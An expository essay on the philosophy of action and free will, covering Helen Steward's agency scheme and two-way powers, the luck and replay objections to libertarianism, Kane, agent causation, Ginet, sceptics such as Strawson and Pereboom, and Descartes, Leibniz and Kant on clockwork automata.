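Many philosophers think an action requires much less than this. On the *causal theory of action*, an action is a bodily movement caused in the right way by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Ted's walk to the fridge is an action because his thirst and his belief that there is beer in it make his legs move. It would still be an action if the state of the world in 1900 had entailed his thirst, his belief and every step.

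The words "in the right way" exclude *deviant causal chains*, in which the right mental state causes the right movement but nobody acts. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, discusses a climber, John, who is holding his companion on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The desire makes him so nervous that his hand opens. The desire causes the movement that would satisfy it, but John has not let go of the rope, even unintentionally.

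Steward thinks nobody has said what the right way is without either allowing counterexamples or presupposing an agent. John Bishop, who defends the causal theory, tried to rule out cases in which a helpful outsider produces the movement a person intends by requiring that information about the movement feed back into the person's own central processes. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, answers that the outsider could read the feedback there and use it to adjust the movement. To exclude this case, Bishop would have to require that the *person* use the feedback, but a person's doing something is what the theory was supposed to explain.

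Steward also thinks the causal theory leaves out much of what people and animals do. People pace up and down, jiggle a foot or cross their legs without any obvious desire to do so. She invites anyone who thinks such movements are rare to watch their own body for ten minutes. A causal theorist can posit unconscious desires, but these look as if they were invented to save the theory. It may be much clearer that simple animals are doing something than that they have beliefs and intentions.

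Even the phrase "bodily movement" worries Steward. A clock has moving parts, but we don't normally say it has a body that it moves. She suspects that when we say something has a body in this sense, we are already thinking of it as an agent.

These are serious problems for the causal theory, but by themselves they don't count against determinism, because even in a deterministic world a foot can jiggle without a desire to jiggle it. Steward has since conceded that her criticisms apply to only one kind of compatibilism, and that compatibilists have other accounts of action to choose from.

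### The agency scheme

Steward describes a way of classifying things that she believes all human minds share, rather than offering a rival definition of action. Psychologists often treat concepts this way, as habits of thought that can exist before the matching word. Young children, for instance, often deny that people are animals but assume that both breathe, eat and feel pain. They already group people with animals, although they don't yet use "animal" for the whole group.

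In the same way, Steward argues, people treat some of the things they meet as agents from infancy, with the first signs at about three months. What she calls the *agency scheme* has five parts. An agent is:

1. a source of its own motion;
2. a centre of subjectivity, if only a rudimentary one;
3. something to which mental terms apply, at least basic ones such as "perceives", "wants" and "tries";
4. the owner and controller of a body;
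5. a suitable target for words like "he" and "she".

We apply parts of the scheme to other things, as when a child talks to a teddy or when a big circle on a screen seems to be "trying" to reach a smaller one. Steward regards these uses as partial or metaphorical.

Although the list doesn't mention openness, Steward thinks the scheme also represents actions as never inevitable, whatever the agent's prior state of mind. Someone may have excellent reasons to get out of bed, want to get up and firmly decide to do so, but they still have to get up. She cites as evidence how easily we understand weakness of will, along with experiments by Shaun Nichols which suggest that people credit agents, but not objects, with the power to do something or not do it.

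This evidence is weak. The example of the man who stays in bed shows that a decision does not guarantee an act, but a determinist can accept that, as with threats. Steward herself criticizes how Nichols defined the belief he was testing.

The scheme could also be wrong about animals. Steward thinks we should assume it is right until someone shows otherwise, because it presumably evolved for its usefulness, and the simplest explanation of that usefulness is that animals really do work differently from inanimate things. Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, is not convinced. People once thought well-adapted animals were the work of a designer. The theory of evolution did away with the designer, but animals are still well adapted. Similarly, Eagle thinks we would go on calling animals agents if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in their bodies.

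Steward's own view of such a discovery gives Eagle some support. She doubts that physics alone could settle whether *everything* is predetermined, since that includes stock market crashes and revolutions as well as particles. But she accepts that the discovery is conceivable, and says she would then withdraw the claim that agency requires openness. She would therefore give up that claim rather than deny that agents exist, which makes openness look more like a hypothesis about how agents work than part of what "agent" means.

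### One-way and two-way powers

When iron rusts, we say that oxygen and water act on it. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward points out that we could equally say that the iron acts on them. None of the three is more active than the others, because rusting will happen once they come together in the right conditions. Oxygen has a *one-way power*, which it must manifest when the conditions are right. A *two-way power* is a power to do something or not to do it in the same circumstances. Steward believes that she has a two-way power to raise her arm now, and that only things with such powers are agents in the strict sense.

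She takes the distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. *Introduction* (2026), which opens a special journal issue on two-way powers, traces the idea back to Plato, who observed that whoever can tell the truth about arithmetic can also lie about it. Aristotle's example was medicine, which a physician can use to heal or to harm. Fire heats wax whenever the two come together and nothing interferes. If medical skill worked like that, a physician who met a patient would heal and harm him at once. Aristotle concluded that desire or choice, not the skill itself, must determine which he does.

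Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, gives a similar argument. At a given moment, a person can have both the power to stand and the power to sit at that moment. If each power had to operate as soon as its conditions were in place, the person would stand and sit at the same time. Steward therefore concludes that the person must be able to exercise or not exercise these powers.

A determinist could draw on Aristotle's answer to argue that the conditions for standing may include wanting to stand, and those for sitting may include wanting to sit. If a person wants only to stand, she will stand, and the argument doesn't show that she could have done otherwise. Steward replies that desire need not be a separate condition in the way that a certain temperature might be for a chemical reaction. Saying that the person wanted to stand may be just another way of saying that she stood voluntarily.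 This is plausible for casual movements, but less so for a craving that lasts all afternoon before anyone acts on it.

Kim Frost has argued that two-way powers make no sense on certain common assumptions about powers. If a single description covers both ways of exercising the power, it is really a one-way power, and if not, it is two one-way powers. Steward answers that the "two ways" are exercising the power and not exercising it. Given an opportunity to sing, someone may exercise her power to sing or stay silent, and staying silent is not an exercise of that power.

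Radium atoms decay at random, and Steward now thinks she was wrong to say in 2012 that portions of radium have such a power too. Water has the power, at noon, to dissolve salt at noon, because it will do so if somebody drops some in. But nobody can make radium emit a particle exactly at noon, and if the emission is truly random, nothing about the radium at noon explains it. The radium does not exercise a power over when the emission happens. Steward still thinks that radium can settle certain matters, so settling alone cannot be enough for agency.

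Not everyone who believes in two-way powers thinks they require indeterminism. Maria Alvarez and Frost have explored compatibilist versions. Buckareff, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, argues that two-way powers are nothing over and above one-way powers. If they were something more, he thinks, an agent's reasons could not properly explain why the agent used the power one way rather than the other. This is close to the objection that undetermined acts would be mere luck. He also argues that such powers would make the agent at least partly non-physical. Steward rejects that description, since her agents are animals made of ordinary physical stuff.

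### The cat and the mouse

When a cat spots a mouse, its instincts may be so strong that it cannot help stalking it. If agency required the ability to refrain, the cat would not be acting, and neither would most animals most of the time.

Steward accepts that the cat may have no choice about whether to stalk, or even whether to stalk right now. But it can still take different routes, creep faster or slower, stop more or less often, and crouch in different places. The cat's action can be described in many ways, and only some of those descriptions need to be open.

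| What the cat does | Could the past and the laws have fixed this? |
|---|---|
| It stalks the mouse | Yes |
| It stalks the mouse now | Yes |
| It goes round the left side of the bush | Perhaps, if other details stay open |
| It moves its body in exactly this way at exactly this time | No, if the cat is acting |

The first two rows are consistent with the last, because the past and the laws can entail that the cat will take *some* path to the mouse without entailing which one. Similarly, the open three-state machine had to leave state C but could go to either A or B.

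According to Steward, an event counts as an action only if, under at least one description, the agent was able not to do it. A parent whose children are in a burning house may be unable to keep from running in, but can choose the front door or the back. An addict who cannot refuse a needle can still choose which arm to inject.

Spiders probably have less freedom than cats, but Steward gives an impressive example in *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. Researchers in the Australian rainforest watched one try and fail to lure its prey from the centre of a web. It disappeared for about an hour, reappeared on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat the other spider. The goal was instinctive, but Steward thinks *Portia* settled the means on the spot. The detour was certainly flexible, but watching the spider cannot show whether it was also undetermined.

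A thought experiment by Michael Garnett challenges the idea that openness lies in the details. A villain called Crazy Singer will kill your family unless you press a button at an exact moment, so you have every reason to press it then. In the same set of *Responses*, Steward makes the case harder by supposing that Singer also specifies every detail of the finger movement, and that you control your finger well enough to comply reliably. No detail seems to be left for you to settle. Yet it would be odd if you were an agent only because you actually lack such precise control.

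Steward concludes that she had overlooked the concentration and care you would need to get the movement right, even with perfect control. If a machine moved your finger, nothing would be up to you, and the movement would not be your action. The relevant openness may therefore be the possibility of failure, which you prevent by making an effort. This captures a real difference between pressing the button and having a machine move your finger. But the possibility of slipping is not a power to refrain, because people do not exercise a power when they slip.

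### The device that stayed off

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Steward uses a Frankfurt-style case from van Inwagen. Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, a neurosurgeon who also wants Ridley out of the way, secretly puts a device in Gunnar's brain. If Gunnar starts to waver, Cosser will switch it on and give him an irresistible desire to shoot. But Gunnar never wavers, so Cosser does nothing.

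Gunnar seems as responsible as any other murderer, even though he could not have avoided shooting Ridley. John Martin Fischer concludes that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism means they could not have done otherwise.

Steward agrees that Gunnar could not have avoided shooting Ridley, but she thinks he could have avoided *performing an act* of shooting him. "Shoot" also covers events that are not acts, such as dropping a gun that goes off and hits someone. If Gunnar had wavered, Cosser would have taken control, and any act would have been Cosser's, with Gunnar as the instrument.

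A causal theorist will reply that the device works by giving Gunnar a desire, and that if this desire causes the shooting in the normal way, Gunnar acts after all. Steward's own example of an addict who acts under a craving he cannot resist makes this reply more plausible. But under her rule, whether Gunnar acts depends on whether the device leaves him anything to settle. If he still settles how he aims and when he fires, he acts and has alternatives of detail.

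Fischer and Derk Pereboom would object that alternatives of detail are not "robust", meaning that they do not help explain why someone deserves praise or blame. For example, nobody admires a parent for entering a burning house by the door rather than the window. Steward agrees, but she thinks these alternatives matter because without any of them there would be no agent to praise or blame. Her answer to Frankfurt is consistent, but it depends entirely on the first premise of her argument, that acting requires settling.

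### Settled long ago, settled now

Randolph Clarke is willing to accept that agents settle things when they act, but he doubts that this requires openness. Suppose someone knocks over the first of four dominoes in a row. The fall of the third settles whether the fourth falls, even if the first push already made that certain. In her book, Steward allows this way of talking but insists that nothing can settle a matter *at a time* if the matter was already settled before then.

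Clarke replies with an example in which he wonders whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. He reads about it, talks to knowledgeable people and makes up his mind. At that moment he settles whether he believes that Oswald acted alone, which he had not done before. But the state of the world long ago, together with the laws of nature, might have entailed that he would form this belief at this moment. It is not contradictory to say that the matter was settled long ago, in the sense that earlier conditions sufficed for it, and that it is settled only now, in the sense that Clarke makes up his mind.

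Steward holds that when an agent moves its body, the whole agent, rather than some event inside it, causes the movement. Clarke points out that this does not exclude determinism either. Wind makes the water in a pond ripple, and earlier conditions may have determined that it would. We need a reason to think that an animal's moving its own body could not be determined in the same way. Refuting the causal theory of action does not give us one, because Clarke's objection does not rely on that theory.

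Steward concedes that adding "at a time" does not separate the two senses of "settle". Her case instead depends on the claim that the ordinary concept of agency involves the stronger sense. She regards whether it does as an empirical question, and offers common intuitions and findings from developmental psychology as suggestive evidence.

But the psychology gives little support to the claim that people ordinarily think of actions as undetermined. Babies seem to distinguish things that move themselves from things that need a push. Yet a baby can expect a cat to move by itself without having any view about whether the past and the laws of nature fixed the cat's path. As things stand, Clarke's objection succeeds. Steward has described one way of understanding action, but she has not shown that it is the ordinary one, or that an animal whose movements were determined would not be acting.

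### What is left for the whole to do

Openness alone would not be enough for agency. If an animal's neurons behaved indeterministically, but everything the animal did was solely the result of what its neurons did, the animal itself would still settle nothing. So Steward has to oppose the idea that the parts determine what the whole does, as well as the idea that the past determines the future.

She illustrates the problem with a computer. We say that a computer opens a program and changes what is on its screen. But changes inside the computer cause the change on the screen, and earlier internal changes cause those. Once we have described what the parts do, nothing is left for the computer itself to do. It is natural to think the same of animals.

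The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this thought into a general objection to *top-down causation*, the influence of a whole on its parts. Suppose a higher-level state, such as trying to type a sentence, arises from a set of conditions in the brain. Why wouldn't those conditions alone cause whatever the trying supposedly causes?

Steward answers with a point about coincidence. Aristotle described a man who goes to a well for a drink and is killed by ruffians he meets there. Even if we found a sufficient cause for the man's being there and another for the ruffians' being there, their meeting could still be a coincidence. When someone types a paragraph, the parts of the brain that handle language must be active, eight fingers must reach the right keys at the right times, the eyes must stay on the screen and the body must remain upright. If we explain this coordination by an earlier arrangement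 of neurons, we only replace one remarkable coincidence with another.

Steward argues that an animal's *trying* to type removes the coincidence by bringing the parts into line. The trying takes place in the brain activity, as the organised working of the whole animal, and is not a mysterious push that comes before it. Steward can even accept that two animals in the same physical state would be in the same mental state, because that claim concerns only a single instant. A belief may last for years while the neurons that sustain it change, and the need to preserve the belief may explain why one arrangement of neurons gives way to the next. *Action as Downward Causation* (Steward, 2017) develops the idea of action as a special case of this kind of influence.

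Bishop finds it hard to accept that agents literally control their own neurons. Steward replies that drivers who have never looked under the bonnet still make the clutch plates move when they press the pedal. The two agree that everything an agent does takes place in the agent's body, but disagree about whether the agent's contribution could be its own if earlier events had necessitated it.

Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, grants much of this but asks why any of it requires openness. Steward's own examples of top-down causation include wheels and whirlpools, and a whirlpool can sweep water molecules round whether or not their movements are determined. Steward also says that a car demolishes a wall even though facts about the impact were sufficient for the wall to fall. If those facts don't prevent the car from being a cause, it is hard to see why sufficient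 facts about neurons should prevent an animal from being one.

Beebee adds that even if top-down causation did need gaps in the laws, laws that gave each outcome a fixed probability would leave gaps. Steward wants more than that, because she thinks the laws only limit what agents can do and don't fix what they will do or how likely they are to do it.

Steward replies that agents, unlike wheels and whirlpools, need indeterminism, because an agent must settle what happens as well as cause it. A stone's mass helps explain why a window broke, but the stone is not an agent. Likewise, showing that a woman's desire for bread helps explain her trip to the shops is not enough to show that she is an agent.

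This distinction is fair, but it still leaves Clarke's question of why settling must be undetermined. Top-down causation may explain how an animal can be more than a collection of parts, but it gives no independent reason to think the animal's actions are undetermined.

It also makes the computer a less straightforward contrast. Opening a program requires a huge number of operations to occur in the right order, and listing the circuits' successive states would not explain why they fit together so well. By Steward's own reasoning about coincidence, we would have to mention something at a higher level, such as the program. So coordination cannot distinguish the typist from the computer. For Steward, the difference has to be that the typist, unlike the computer, can do more than one thing in exactly the same circumstances.

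## Why chance alone is not volition

An unstable atom also seems able to do more than one thing in the same circumstances. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing earlier determines when the atom will decay, and physics gives only the chance that it will decay within a certain time. An atom with a half-life of one hour has one chance in two of decaying in the next hour, however old it is. Of two identical atoms of this kind, one may decay within a minute while the other lasts for several hours.

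A radioactive atom meets the openness condition, but nobody credits it with volition, so openness cannot be enough. Connecting the atom to a person doesn't give the person volition either. Suppose a surgeon wires one to the judge's brain so that the judge's hand goes up if the atom decays before noon and stays down otherwise. (A die would work equally well, as would the kind of random draw that picks a language model's next word.) The judge now has two possible futures, but he has less control over his hand than before the operation.

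The problem here is that the atom, not the judge, fixes what his hand does. According to the *luck objection*, every undetermined act has this problem. In *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism*, C. D. Broad (1934) imagined someone torn between doing A and doing B, with nothing fixing in advance how strong each desire will be. If he does A because that desire happened to be stronger, Broad thought, his doing A is "an accident, lucky or unlucky as the case may be", and nobody deserves praise or blame for it.

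### Replaying the same moment

Van Inwagen believes in free will and thinks determinism would rule it out, but he also devised the best-known version of the luck objection. In it, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing earlier fixes which she will do. After she answers, God returns the universe to exactly its state just before her choice and lets it run forward again, many times. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes his figures, which add up if we count the original occasion as well as the replays.

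| Replays | Truths | Lies | Share of truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 48 | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 493 | 508 | 49.3% |

A fair coin would do much the same. In about a thousand tosses, the share of heads usually falls within three percentage points of a half. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching the replays mount up would become convinced that Alice's next answer was a matter of chance. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

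1. Suppose that Alice answers freely, and that this requires her answer not to be predetermined.
2. Then everything about Alice and the world just beforehand is consistent with her lying and with her telling the truth.
3. If God replayed the moment thousands of times, she would sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth.
4. Just before any one replay, say number 5,087, it is a matter of chance which she will do.
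5. Later replays make no difference to the first run, so her answer was a matter of chance then too.
6. Therefore she did not answer freely.

The story is persuasive largely because the share of replays in which Alice tells the truth is stable, but the argument doesn't depend on that stability. Pruss (2022) lists three possible patterns. The share could settle somewhere between none and all, every replay could go the same way, or the share could keep changing. None of these would look like the freedom that libertarians want. If Alice told the truth every time, we would suspect that something had fixed her answer, and if the share never settled, she would seem even more erratic than a coin.

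Alice's character, memories and reasons are the same at the start of all 1,001 runs, so they cannot explain why she tells the truth in 493 and lies in the other 508.

One reply is that Alice's reasons do explain her answer, whether she lies or tells the truth. Suppose her promise to be honest gives her a 70% chance of telling the truth, and her fear of embarrassment gives her a 30% chance of lying. If she tells the truth, it is because of the promise, and if she lies, it is because of the fear. Christopher Franklin develops a reply of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. This reply shows that an undetermined answer need not be senseless, as a twitch would be. But Alice has both the promise and the fear in every run. They explain why she tells the truth in about 700 runs out of a thousand, but not why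 this run is one of the 700.

A better reply is that "a matter of chance" can mean either that nothing earlier fixed the answer, which libertarians accept from the start, or that nobody controlled the answer, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Step 4 follows from step 3 only in the first sense, but step 6 needs the second. Pointing out this gap does not explain what Alice's control consists in. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish undetermined acts from results that somebody has openly randomised, like the movement of the judge's hand after the operation.

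Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by moving the chance earlier. In Alfred Mele's version, it is undetermined which beliefs come to mind while an agent deliberates, but her final judgement may then determine her decision. If God rewinds only as far as the judgement, Alice answers the same way every time, so her answer fails the openness condition when she gives it. If he rewinds to before the beliefs came to mind, her answers vary again, but she does not control which beliefs come to mind. A defender of volition therefore has to explain how Alice can control an answer that is still open when she acts.

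### Trying to do two things at once

The American philosopher Robert Kane thinks a free act can be determined. An honest woman may be unable to lie to a friend and still be responsible for telling the truth, as long as earlier, undetermined acts of her own helped make her honest. Kane calls these earlier acts *self-forming actions* and thinks people perform them when torn between two courses.

Suppose Alice believes she ought to tell the truth but is tempted to lie, and she tries to resist the temptation. Kane holds that her effort has no exact strength, much as a particle, on some readings of quantum mechanics, has no exact position and momentum together. Whether she will succeed is therefore undetermined. Whichever answer she chooses, she chooses it for a reason and without coercion, and by choosing she makes that reason the one she most wants to act on.

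Kane first answers the replay objection by denying that an exact replay is possible. If Alice's effort has no exact strength, it cannot be repeated exactly. Randolph Clarke and Timothy O'Connor dispute this, and Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji point out that the objection works just as well if the runs are as similar as possible.

Kane's other answer uses the example of a man who strikes a glass tabletop, trying to break it, when it is undetermined whether the glass will shatter. If it does, he may well be responsible for breaking it, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. In the same way, Alice can take credit for telling the truth if she was trying to. To cover the runs in which she lies, Kane later added a second effort, so that she is trying to choose the truth and the lie at the same time. Whichever she chooses, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do.

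It isn't clear what it would be to try to make one particular choice, as opposed to trying to make up one's mind, and trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. The comparison also has a problem, because the man is responsible for the broken glass only if he was free when he struck it, so Alice is responsible for her choice only if her efforts were free too. Broad considered this kind of proposal in 1934. If a person makes an effort in support of one desire, and nothing determines that he will make it, then the effort just happened.

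Kane answers that Alice is responsible for her efforts because her earlier free choices shaped the character behind them. This cannot be true of her first free choice. Mele suggests that it need not be true, because a small child's first choices carry so little responsibility. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy surely deserves *some* credit, even if there was a chance he would snatch it. He may well deserve it, but a critic will say that we think so because we don't think his decision was luck.

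On Kane's account, the success of one of the two efforts settles the outcome. The replay objection therefore returns, because Alice makes both efforts in every run and nothing about her explains why one succeeds in 493 runs and the other in 508. Kane has, however, found a difference between Alice and the judge with the device. Whichever answer Alice gives, she was trying to give it for a reason of her own, whereas the atom moves the judge's hand whatever he is trying to do. Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, also argues that a theory in which events cause free acts without determining them can meet the classic objections.

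But people could also try to do things for reasons of their own in a deterministic world, so we still need to know what the openness adds. Kane answers that openness gives Alice *dual* control, which she can exercise in either of two ways, while in a deterministic world she could exercise it in only one. That is an advantage if she has control at all.

### The agent as the cause

Agent causation would give Alice a more direct part in the outcome. McKay (2022), in *Is Agent Causation Possible?*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that free agents, not their motives, cause what they do. Pasnau (2024) quotes James Van Cleve's remark that people in Reid's day took agent causation for granted and regarded causation by *events* as a dubious new idea of David Hume's.

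The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in the twentieth century. He argued that a free act includes at least one event that no other event causes. In a passage that Sider quotes, he concludes that the cause of this event "can only be the agent". The agent is a *substance*, a thing that persists through time, rather than an event.

In Timothy O'Connor's more detailed version of the idea, Alice causes herself to have an intention to tell the truth, and her decision is the whole process of her causing that intention. She decides because of a desire to be honest, even if that desire causes nothing, as long as she had it beforehand and the intention she forms is an intention to satisfy it.

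Critics find this last claim odd. Dry brush can help explain why lightning started a fire, but only because the dryness helped cause the fire. If Alice's desire plays no part in causing her decision, it is hard to see how the desire could explain it.

In all these versions, Alice herself settles the outcome. Van Inwagen thinks the replay objection still applies. In some replays she causes a brain event that leads her to tell the truth, and in others she causes one that leads her to lie, although everything about her beforehand is the same. Adding agent causation therefore doesn't seem to make her answer any less a matter of chance.

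A defender can answer that the runs differ in how Alice uses her control, and that this is not luck. On this view, control is something she can use differently in the same circumstances, so it is no surprise that nothing earlier explains how she uses it. This answer is consistent, and it is the best one available to a libertarian, but it works only if causing an outcome as an agent amounts to controlling it.

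The atom gives us a reason to doubt that it does. Many recent defenders of agent causation try to make it less mysterious by arguing that things of every kind are causes, as when water dissolves salt or the sun burns skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an electron might then also determine what it does without anything determining it to do so. The atom could likewise count as the source of its own decay. The entry suggests that a free agent may differ from an electron by acting for a purpose. This is plausible, but an agent could act for a purpose in a deterministic world too, so purpose does not explain why Alice's answer must be open.

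### Why then and not a moment later?

Broad thought agent causation was impossible, because the existence of an agent who persists through time cannot explain *when* an act begins. Suppose Alice answers at five seconds past noon. She was also there a second earlier and a second later. If the cause of her answer is just Alice, and not anything that happened to her or in her, it is hard to see why the answer came when it did. Broad concluded that if anything determines when an event begins, at least part of the cause must be another event. He argued that when we say a stone broke a window, we mean that the stone's hitting the window broke it.

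The American philosopher Carl Ginet made the objection more precise. He argued that only a difference between Alice at five seconds past and Alice a second earlier could explain the timing, but Alice as such is the same at both times.

O'Connor replies that Broad and Ginet are asking for an explanation of why Alice answered when she did rather than at another time, and that no libertarian can provide one for every free act. A dose of radiation could cause a tumour even if nothing explained why the tumour began in May rather than June. Clarke replies instead that a free act has two causes, the agent and her reasons, and that the reasons occur at particular times. If Alice remembered her promise at four seconds past noon, that helps explain why she answered a second later.

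Clarke's reply creates a new puzzle, which McKay credits to Michael McKenna and Derk Pereboom. If Alice's reasons make her 70% likely to tell the truth, nothing about Alice apart from those reasons explains why she should cause truthful answers at that rate. Clarke needs a law of nature to make the rate match the probability set by her reasons, and such a law looks suspiciously convenient.

McKay accepts O'Connor's reply but raises a new difficulty. Whatever causes an event must at least help to explain it. If we cite Alice's honesty, her promise or her state of mind, we cite something about her, and McKay counts a thing's having a property as an event. If we leave all of that out, we are left only with the fact that Alice exists, which explains nothing she does.

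An agent-causalist could answer that people cause things *by* doing things. For example, a cook burns the toast by leaving it under the grill. The cook is the cause, but what the cook did, and when, explains the burning. This answer does not help Chisholm, because he holds that a free act has to begin with something that no event causes. If Alice causes her answer by doing something else first, we can ask what caused that earlier action.

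Broad therefore did not show that agent causation is impossible. But O'Connor's reply, which seems to me the strongest, requires him to accept that nothing explains why Alice answers when she does, just as nothing explains why she tells the truth in this run and lies in the next.

### Acts without causes

Ginet agrees that an act cannot be up to the agent if earlier events cause it, even if they do not determine it, because whether it occurs would then depend on chance. But he does not think the agent causes it either. On his account, a free act need have no cause at all. A simple mental act is an action because it has what Ginet calls an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the agent *as if* she is directly making it happen.

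Acts without causes can still have reasons. In one of Ginet's examples, which the Stanford entry adapts, a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. She wants the glasses and would also like her friend's company, though she knows he needs to sleep. She goes in, knowing she may wake him. According to Ginet, she goes in to get her glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends her entry to satisfy that desire. She goes in to wake her friend only if she also intends her entry to do that.

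But suppose that her wish for company causes her to go in, and her desire for the glasses has no effect. She could still have the intention Ginet describes, yet it seems wrong to say that she went in for the glasses. The actish feeling doesn't help. Ginet accepts that stimulating a person's brain could produce an event with that feeling, and such an event hardly seems to be the person's act.

There is also good evidence that many ordinary acts have causes. Tony goes out to buy a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that, and if she had asked for nothing, he would have stayed at home. Her request looks like a cause of his trip, so if free acts had to be uncaused, people would rarely act freely.

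On Ginet's account, nothing settles the outcome except the act itself. Alice tells the truth in some replays and lies in others, and each act feels like her own doing. The replay objection applies here in its simplest form, because Ginet leaves nothing to connect the act to Alice except that it is hers. Hugh McCann, who holds a similar view, thinks the activeness of an act cannot be explained in other terms. He may be right, but this gives someone who suspects that the act is mere chance no reason to change their mind.

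### The sceptics

Broad concluded that people probably have no free will whether or not determinism is true. The contemporary philosophers Galen Strawson and Derk Pereboom reach similar conclusions through different arguments.

Information Philosopher describes Strawson's "basic" argument as a logical proof that nobody can be responsible for what they do. When Alice acts for a reason, she acts as she does because of the way she is. To be truly responsible for what she does, she must therefore be responsible for the way she is. But if she had chosen to be that way, she would have made that choice because of the way she was before, and so on back to a time before she could choose anything. The argument does not assume determinism, and adding chance does not help, because Alice is no more responsible for a character she got by luck than for one she inherited.

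Kane accepts that Alice must be responsible for her character but denies that each choice that shaped it must reflect a character she was already responsible for. He thinks the regress stops at her first self-forming actions. O'Connor and Ginet can reject an earlier step, because they hold that the way Alice is limits and influences what she does without settling it. She can then be responsible for her answer even if she never chose her character.

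Pereboom is open to the possibility that free will could exist, but thinks it probably does not. His case has four premises:

1. If earlier events beyond Alice's control determine her answer, she does not have the control that responsibility requires.
2. If earlier events cause her answer without determining it, nothing about her settles which answer she gives, so she still lacks that control.
3. She would have it only if she caused her answer as an agent.
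4. The evidence is against the existence of agents who cause things in this way.

Libertarians all accept the first premise, but they disagree about which of the others is false.

| Libertarian | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kane | 2 | Alice controls her answer if it is the success of her own effort |
| Reid, Chisholm, O'Connor | 4 | People do cause their free acts as agents |
| Ginet | 3 | An act can be up to Alice without her, or anything else, causing it |

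Pereboom defends the fourth premise by arguing that agents of this kind would not be subject to laws of nature, while the evidence suggests that everything is. If physics gave TRUTH a 70% chance, and people were free to ignore it, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they told the truth 70% of the time. Clarke disputes that agent causation has to be lawless. If he is right, agents could conform to the probabilities, but he would still have to explain why they do.

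Strawson's argument threatens responsibility more than it threatens volition in the two-part sense, because the source condition requires Alice to fix which answer she gives, not to have made herself the kind of person who gives it. Pereboom's second premise is a more serious problem for volition because it concerns the source condition directly. Kane and Ginet each give a reason to think an undetermined act can belong to the person who performs it, but neither explains how that person fixes which act it is. Agent causation would explain this if it exists and if causing an outcome in this way amounts to controlling it.

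## What separates an agent from a clockwork mechanism

A mechanical clock runs and strikes the hour without anyone prompting it, but nobody thinks it has volition. It is harder to say why not. In a typical pendulum clock, a weight hangs from a cord wound round a drum. As the weight falls, it turns the drum, which drives a train of gears ending in a toothed *escape wheel*. The weight would drop in seconds without the *escapement*, a rocking piece linked to the pendulum that blocks the escape wheel and lets one tooth past for every full swing. Each passing tooth also gives the pendulum a small push, which replaces the energy it loses to friction. If a full swing takes two seconds and the wheel has 30 teeth, the wheel turns once a minute. Gears slow this down by a factor of 60 for the minute hand and by another factor of 12 for the hour hand.

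Four features of the clock might disqualify it as an agent:

1. Its course is predetermined. If nothing interferes, the present positions of the weight, wheels and pendulum fix where the hands will be in an hour.
2. It is rigid. It does the same thing whether or not anybody needs to know the time.
3. Someone outside it has to wind it.
4. Its purpose is its maker's. It keeps time because a clockmaker wanted it to.

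Ordinary clocks have all four, so people who compare animals or human beings to clockwork may have quite different complaints in mind.

### Descartes, Leibniz and Kant on automata

René Descartes argued in 1637 that the bodies of animals are machines made by God. He thought we could not tell a real monkey from a machine with the same organs and outward form, but that we could tell a person from a machine in human form. The machine might cry out when touched, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. It would also fail at some tasks, however well it did others, because it would need a particular arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is useful in every situation. Descartes therefore did not take the skill of animals as evidence that they reason, since a clock made of wheels and weights measures time better than we do.

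This argument assumes that machines behave rigidly. Language models can now answer almost anything people say to them, so Descartes was wrong about what machines could do with words. He may not have thought animals were completely rigid either. *Necessity, Contingency, and Freedom in Descartes' Physiology* rejects the usual view that he saw animals as pre-programmed devices and argues that he allowed them a kind of freedom to respond sensibly to the unexpected. Pierre Gassendi, one of his critics, had told him about a dog that matched its barks to a trumpet, even when the player suddenly sped up. A dog's body could presumably do this while obeying deterministic laws.

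The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz applied the comparison to people. He called the human soul "a kind of spiritual automaton" and held that everything in it is certain and determined beforehand. He thought a free act requires understanding, a source within the agent, and *contingency*, which means that the act could have failed to happen without contradiction. Contingency is much weaker than the openness condition. Ted staying on the sofa involves no contradiction, but on Leibniz's view Ted always follows his strongest inclination, and his previous state determines which inclination is strongest.

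Leibniz therefore cannot use predetermination to distinguish a soul from a clock. He relies partly on the fact that a clock needs winding, whereas he thinks that, strictly speaking, nothing outside a soul except God ever acts on it. In his view, all a soul's states arise from its own nature, and God arranged in advance for them to correspond to the body's. But he thinks every simple substance is independent in this way, so he needs understanding, which is not on the list of four, to distinguish the free ones. He gives no weight to the feeling of independence, arguing that a compass needle that enjoyed turning north would think it turned by itself, because it could not perceive the magnetic matter moving it.

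In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant denied that human acts are free in the sense that morality needs just because their causes are our own ideas and desires. Some philosophers call such acts free, much as people sometimes call a clock's motion free because the clock moves its own hands. Kant called this "a wretched subterfuge". He argued that whether the causes are wheels or ideas, they result from earlier states, which result from still earlier ones, and nobody has any power over the past. If our freedom were only this, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device that rotates meat over a fire by itself once wound up.

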